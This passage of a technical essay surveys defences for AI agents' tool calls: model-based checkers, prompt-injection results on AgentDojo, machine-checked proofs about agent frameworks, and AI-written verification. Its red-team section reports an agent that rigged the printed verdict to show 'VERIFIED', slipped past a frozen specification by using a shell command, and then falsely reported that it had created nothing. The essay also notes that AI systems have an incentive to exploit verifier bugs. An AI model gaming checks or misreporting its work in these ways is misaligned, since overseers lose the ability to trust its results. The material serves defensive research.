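Son's revision also corrected the model's judgment time from 65 to 358 milliseconds per call, because the first figure was the time to process a single token. Authors rarely replace flattering figures this openly. Those who haven't recounted may have similar gaps in their own systems.

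### When the checker is a language model

Even when every call goes through a check, the check can be wrong. Son wrote and labelled 101 calls and tested Governed MCP on them. It allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a language model makes the TCB probabilistic. They compare it to the hardware setting that stops a processor from running data as code. If that setting worked only 99% of the time, nobody would build a defence on it, because attackers would look for the other 1%. They also say that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy, and that attackers can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. They consider it "perhaps impossible" to build a provable defence on a probabilistic TCB.

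The argument is strong when the model makes the final decision, but it doesn't apply to every design that includes a model. Even if both models in CaMeL failed completely, the interpreter would still block mail to an unknown address unless the user approved it. Neither model is therefore part of the TCB for that policy, though both are for a broader policy such as "the agent does what the user asked".

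Another reply is that fixed rules miss too much. Son gives the example of a command that overwrites a disk with zeros. It contains none of the filter's suspicious phrases, but the model identified it as destructive. When Son removed the model, the system's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous calls it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. This shows that the model was better than Son's particular rules, but stricter rules might have narrowed the gap.

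Rules also have to suit the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for software projects. The right policy allows only a comment on that issue, but nobody can write it until the user makes the request. In ToolFence, a system by Li and colleagues, a model reads the user's request and the tools' specifications, then lists the permitted actions, including where each important value may come from. An ordinary program checks every call against the list. If the agent needs something that isn't on it, another model decides whether to extend the list.

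With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack fell by 2 percentage points. A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If none of 600 attacks succeeds, for example, the rate could still be about 0.5%. The model that extends the list also reviews proposals from an agent that may already be following an attacker's instructions. If it approves a bad one, later calls of the same kind can go through without another review.

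Agent-Sentry learns normal behaviour from earlier runs, then compares important values with a list of known ones. It uses a model only when these checks can't settle a case, to compare the proposed action with the user's request. In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. The agent itself reports where each value came from, and Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy.

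A model is much safer as a checker if it can only refuse. When a call needs approval from both the fixed rules and the model, the model's mistakes can block legitimate work but can't permit anything that the rules forbid. Any guarantee from the rules still holds, and the model may catch attacks that the rules miss. ToolFence lets a model add permissions, which gives up some of this protection but makes it possible to complete tasks that nobody could plan in advance.

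### What each design trusts

All these designs also rely on the policy being right. The table lists the other main things that each one trusts:

| Design | What it trusts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Controller, tools and text supplied by the user | No evaluation |
| CaMeL | Interpreter, labels, tools and the user's approvals | 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% undefended |
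| Uppala's proxy | Tool registry, its tags and the issuer of identity tokens | No forbidden calls in 200 tasks, by construction |
| Millstone and colleagues' proxy | Platform, proxy, connector and the systems that carry out calls | Failures down from 57.6% to 0.2% |
| FORGE | Monitor, interception of every action and record of dependencies | As secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo, with more tasks completed |
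| AgentKernel | Identity registry, local kernel, adapters, eBPF and the absence of other routes | No evaluation |
| Governed MCP | Operating system, sandbox and the model it loads | 30 of 37 dangerous calls blocked |
| ToolFence | Controller, tool specifications and the models that set permissions | Attacks down from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo |
| Agent-Sentry | Scaffolding, tool code, the underlying model and the user | 94.3% of successful injections blocked |

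Most of these designs assume that the tools do what they declare, that the registry is intact, or that no call can avoid the check. Each assumption has failed in practice, the first with postmark-mcp, the second with the registries that accepted a test entry, and the third with Anthropic's wrongly connected tests. But the evaluations mostly measure how well a design resists a misled model when the components around it work properly.

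The connector in Millstone and colleagues' design is an adapter that can weaken a good policy, because the proxy checks only what the connector translates. Suppose the mail tool accepts a blind-copy field but the connector's developer left it out of the translation. Even under a policy that limits recipients, the proxy would then approve the call without checking that field. Millstone and colleagues say that a system must deny such calls or control them in some other way.

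Their proxy also keeps the password for the outside system on its own side, so an agent that bypasses the proxy can't log in. This doesn't protect against a malicious mail adapter, which needs the password to work.

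## Since 2025: machine-checked proofs about agent frameworks

Researchers have tested most policy checks for AI agents but have not proved that they work, and the word "verified" can mislead. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system for recording what agents do, as relying on a "verified kernel", but offers only proof sketches and adversarial tests of that kernel and leaves machine-checked proofs for later.

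*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes PC³, an early attempt at real proofs about programs that a language model writes. The prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the program makes a dangerous call, such as opening a file, the language model must also prove that the call is safe. In a case study, the code provably avoided path traversal, a mistake that lets a crafted file name give access to files outside the permitted folder.

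Like Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, this method needs the whole program before the program runs. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, so a proof about an agent has to cover the software that executes those calls.

### Proving the framework safe for any model

In 2026, Moon and Varshney published a machine-checked proof about agent frameworks, which are reusable scaffolding for building agents. Their technique, containment verification, assumes nothing about how the language model behaves. In Dafny, they represent the model as a havoc oracle, a method that returns an action but has no code. The verifier must therefore allow for every action of the declared type, including any that an attacker might want.

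The theorem connects an abstract specification *A* with a concrete description *C* of how the framework operates. At each step, the framework is in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, emits a boundary event *e* and moves to a new state *s′*. A boundary event represents an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file. If the framework refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect. A policy *Π(s, a, e, s′)* is true when the step is permitted.

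The theorem has two premises:

- **The specification is safe.** For every possible sequence of actions, every step of *A* obeys its policy *Π_A*.
- **The framework refines the specification.** *A* and *C* start in matching states. Whenever *C* takes a step, *A* can take one with the same action and a matching event, and both end in matching states. If *A*'s step obeys *Π_A*, then *C*'s step obeys *Π_C*.

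It follows that every step of *C* obeys *Π_C*, whatever the language model does. The proof is short:

1. Take any run of *C*, and list the actions that the language model chose.
2. *A* starts in a matching state, so by the second premise it can match *C*'s first step, then the next, and so on. This gives a run of *A* with exactly the same actions.
3. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so every step in this run of *A* obeys *Π_A*.
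4. By the last part of the second premise, every step of *C* obeys *Π_C*.

This is the same kind of step-by-step matching that the seL4 team used. The argument doesn't depend on why the language model chose its actions, so a more capable model can't invalidate the theorem by choosing more cleverly.

### PocketFlow and the test for empty specifications

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework whose main loop moves an agent from one task to the next. They verified a version that accepts four kinds of action, proving that it lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The tool rule, like Uppala's proxy, restricts which tools the agent may call but not what it does with them.

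Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny then checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

When an AI writes its own specification, the result may be so weak that any program would satisfy it. Moon and Varshney's first precaution was to hide the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. Each specification then had to pass three tests:

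1. Dafny must accept it as well-formed.
2. Remove almost everything from the proof. Verification must now fail, because otherwise there was nothing to prove.
3. Have a language model insert a plausible mistake into the proof. Verification must fail again.

Every specification passed, including some that were partly empty. Moon and Varshney had repeated the process with the code visible to see what difference hiding it made. One of their two example agents retrieved documents, and its data didn't fit the template for the safety property. Because of this mismatch, the model with access to the code left the relevant field blank. The property then required only that every item on a list be permitted, and the list was always empty. Dafny accepted it, and the three tests didn't detect the problem because they covered a different part of the proof.

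Without access to the code, the model put the agent's data into the template's fields under other names, so the property had some content. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each such list can contain something. They tried only two agents, so the results don't show how often this problem occurs.

The theorem is about *C*, but the program that runs is Python that Dafny's compiler generated from the verified code. Moon and Varshney tested this program with permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The compiler and the verifier are still trusted components, along with the parser that turns the language model's text into an action and the shim that passes the action on.

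### Where the blind copy fits

Moon and Varshney's theorem is about events. It applies to real mail and files only under effect exclusivity, which requires every outside effect available to the agent to pass through the modelled interface and appear as an event.

The company's mail rule shows why this matters. Suppose the action type includes *SendMail(to, subject, body)*, with the matching event *MailSent(to)*. The policy permits this event only if *to* ⊆ *In*, where *In* is the set of the company's own addresses.

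1. The verifier considers every possible *SendMail* action, including one addressed to a competitor. The framework emits *MailSent* only after it has checked the addresses, so both premises hold.
2. The theorem follows. Whatever the language model does, no *MailSent* event will ever contain an outside address.
3. The agent writes to Maria. The framework emits *MailSent({Maria})*, which the policy permits, and passes the message to the mail adapter.
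4. The adapter delivers it to Maria and to the other firm.

The second delivery is a real effect with no corresponding event, so it violates the extra assumption, but the theorem is still true. The theorem proves the first line of the mail argument, that the checker is correct, but the line about the adapter, *sent(c)* ⊆ *to(c)*, is still an assumption.

A developer could extend the verified layer to include the adapter and define the event as the list of addresses passed to the mail server. The added line would then produce an event with an outside address, and the proof would fail. The proof would still not cover the mail server itself, so a contractor's private address on the "all-staff" list would still receive company mail.

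The interface also has to be narrow. If one permitted action is "run this command", as it is in many coding agents, the agent can use it to send mail by another route. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than whatever controls that command.

### A wider permission that breaks a task

Containment verification starts from a fixed policy, but companies keep changing what their agents may do. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for permissions that run out, such as the right to send one message. A core proved in Lean checks every call and deducts it from the agent's allowance before the tool runs.

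Their opening example is a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists two single-use permissions, one for B followed by one for A. For each call, the checker uses the first permission on the list that fits and has not run out.

Now somebody widens the first permission to cover either object:

| Agent's calls | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | A allowed, B refused |
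| Delete B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Delete A twice | Second refused | Both allowed |

In the first row, deleting A now uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B. In the last row, the agent can delete A twice by using both permissions. The change has broken a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. A developer who tested the change by deleting B first would see no problem.

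A cleverer way of choosing permissions wouldn't solve this, because the right choice depends on requests the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and the agent first asks to delete A. If the checker uses up the first permission, a later request to delete B will fail. If it uses up the second, a later request to delete C will fail.

Agenra therefore checks the change itself. It looks for a way to match the old and new allowances so that whenever the old policy could cover a call, the new one can too, and the two still match after the call. Raising a limit passes because the new policy always has at least as much left. The widened permission fails because after A is gone, the old policy can still cover B but the new one can't.

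Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change from an open-source application. But the method can reject a harmless revision, and a perfect score on test cases the researchers wrote themselves is weak evidence of how often that would happen in practice.

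A certificate also doesn't mean a revision is safe. In another example, an agent has to send Alice a summary of a private report, and the policy lets it do so once. Raising the limit to two preserves every task that worked before, so Agenra certifies the change, but the agent can now send the summary twice. Somebody has to check separately that the new policy forbids what it should.

The Lean proofs cover the core's decisions. The following parts are still trusted:

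- **The Python layer** translates the policy, passes calls to the core and starts the tools. The barrier between the agent and this layer doesn't hold against arbitrary Python code in the same process.
- **Lean's compiler and runtime** turn the core into a running program. kirancodes.me reported the memory error in this runtime that a small ZIP file could trigger.
- **The tools** must have only the effects that the application declares for them.
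- **The application's own rules** must be right about which data is confidential, which directory to believe and what the summary tool removes.
- **Human reviewers** must judge well, because the core checks only that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before.

The certificates for revisions also assume that the system handles one call at a time and that outside services would give the same answers under both policies.

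Agenra's mail tool declares a single effect, a message to the address in its recipient field. The core looks up the address that the tool will receive, compares it with Alice's and deducts one message. This stops an agent from substituting another address. If the adapter then adds a blind copy, the core's records will still show one message to Alice.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Many adapters are short programs, so someone could in principle prove each one correct. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical. The original proof of seL4, a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools.

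In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software with random inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

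Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. A fuzzer can run such a program on huge numbers of inputs, but not on all of them. Claude turned the tests into statements of roughly this form, where *n* is a fixed limit:

*For every input of at most n bytes, the test program does not crash with a memory error.*

It then proved these statements for 239 entry points, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A typical proof had about 600,000 lines. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked every proof, so nobody had to read them. When a proof failed because of a real bug, Claude repaired the library and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

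The proofs are about compiled code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. But they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. They don't apply to the machine code for Intel and Arm processors, which most servers use. They also don't cover inputs above the size limit or functions that the test programs never call.

Comparing these proofs with seL4's is useful for judging their cost but not their strength, because these theorems don't cover whether a library does its job. A decompression library could satisfy a theorem about memory errors and still return the wrong file every time. The mail adapter could satisfy the same kind of theorem and still add an address to a list, because doing so doesn't crash anything.

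The choice of property also helped the project cover so many libraries. "Does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

Smaller projects better show how much time AI saves when people also want to prove that a program does the right thing. According to Lean (2026), the proof assistant's own website, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, about four times as long. Claude handled the routine parts, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

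Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof that accepted transactions can always pay their fees. Writing the proof by hand took four person-weeks in 2025, and the company thinks agents would now cut this to less than one. The proof covers a model of the software, so someone also has to check that the code matches the model.

### Untrusted authors, verified checkers

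Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. A small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, and the model then tries again.

This is a good argument for proof assistants with a small core, such as Isabelle. Many verifiers, including Verus and Dafny, instead rely on a large program called a solver. Verus, which checks Rust programs, turns each check into a formula that can be true only if the program could go wrong. The solver then searches for a way to make the formula true. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning there is none, Verus accepts the program. Solvers have had bugs that made them return this result wrongly, and an AI that gets credit for passing the verifier has a reason to exploit them.

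Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and neither the agents nor the solvers are trusted. Whenever a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it must also produce a certificate that a simpler program can check. For example, suppose a formula requires all of these to be true:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

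The certificate first states that *x* must be true and cites lines 1 and 2. To check this, the checker sets *x* to false. Line 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes line 2 false, so *x* must be true. The certificate next cites lines 3 and 4. With *x* true, line 3 forces *y* to be true, which makes line 4 false, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four lines. The checker only has to follow this argument, which the solver may have searched for hours to find.

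The checkers also need proofs, which the agents write as follows:

1. A person decides what to build. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, and the person and other agents review it. The system then stops the agents that do the later work from editing it.
2. Agents prove that if a checker following this specification accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is right. Isabelle generates a slow reference checker from the proof.
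3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus.
4. A separate agent repeats every check from the beginning. A further tool compares the proofs' unproved assumptions with a "trust manifest", a list of everything that users must still take for granted.

Verus relies on a solver, so Philipp's system also requires certificates for the solver's answers that Verus used. It certified all 3,726 of them, from 20 pieces of software, including the checkers. The other software was Philipp's own examples, so this result doesn't show how well the system would handle other people's code.

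The fast checkers are large, at about 87,000 lines of Rust in total, so confidence in them has to come from the proofs and from comparing them with the reference checkers. The precaution still seems worthwhile, because Philipp found serious faults in several existing checkers. One checker, drat-trim, read −010 as −8, because a leading zero can indicate base eight. As a result, it treated a formula as contradictory when it was not.

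### What the red team got past

Philipp then tried to make the system approve false claims. The verified checkers rejected every bad certificate, but the ordinary tools around them, which the same agents had written, failed in six ways. For example, the system stopped agents from changing a frozen specification with an editor but not with a shell command, and it accepted tests that tested nothing.

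The most revealing failure was in the code that prints the result. An attacking agent changed it so that a setting outside the program could replace the printed verdict. The checker still rejected the bad certificate, but the screen showed "VERIFIED". The proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed it. The agent also claimed in its final report that it had created nothing.

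Philipp fixed all six faults and repeated the attacks, which then failed. The protections still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could probably get around them with a method they don't detect.

People don't review any of the code or proofs in this system, but they still have to read the specifications and decide whether to accept what the manifest lists. Philipp gives an example that no automatic check would catch. The specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false certificate. A checker that secretly copied its input to another destination would satisfy this specification, which doesn't cover extra outputs, and the agents' proof would be valid. Philipp did not build such a checker, but it would be another version of the blind copy.

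### Could every adapter have a proof?

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded a company that builds AI for verification, told the *New York Times* that it is now possible to do something that wasn't possible before. Metz raises the usual objection in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything. Philipp likewise writes that "specifications are the remaining risk".

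Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when AI wrote the proofs, most of the human work went into the definitions and the statements to be proved, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. The company warns that a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean, but it found this much easier than checking the original arguments by hand.

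Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply, has a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and that the team doesn't promise the three agree.

One bug-finding experiment roughly measured how much it helps to know what a program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated, but only eight when it had to work out the rules from the code. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty of writing specifications, because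 being told the right rule also hints at where the bug is. Newer models are getting better at inferring the rules. In a related test using code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs without help and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, although the newer models may have remembered some of them from training.

For adapters, the specification may be easier to write than these examples suggest. The company's mail adapter needs something like this:

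*For every call c, the adapter gives the mail server exactly the addresses in to(c), and it sends data nowhere else.*

The first half rules out the blind copy, and the second rules out a secret connection to another server. A person can read both in a minute. Much of the statement would also work for other mail adapters, so reviewers could write that part once and ask for a new proof whenever the code changed. Theorem's *lf-lean* recommends a general version of this approach, in which people define how to generate specifications for a whole type of task instead of writing each one.

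The proof would also have to cover the adapter's dependencies, and somebody would have to check that the proven version was the one that ran. Users can't check either if the adapter runs on its publisher's computers. For an adapter that handles payments or cloud accounts, the proof would also need a model of a service that another company can change at any time.

Easily produced proofs therefore look most useful for adapters that run locally and communicate with the outside world through a simple, stable protocol. For these, "no undeclared effects" is a fairly clear requirement, and AI may soon make it practical to prove. Specifying that an agent did what its user wanted is much harder, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with that. Easier proof production could even make things worse if companies generate thousands of proofs and nobody reads the statements being proved.
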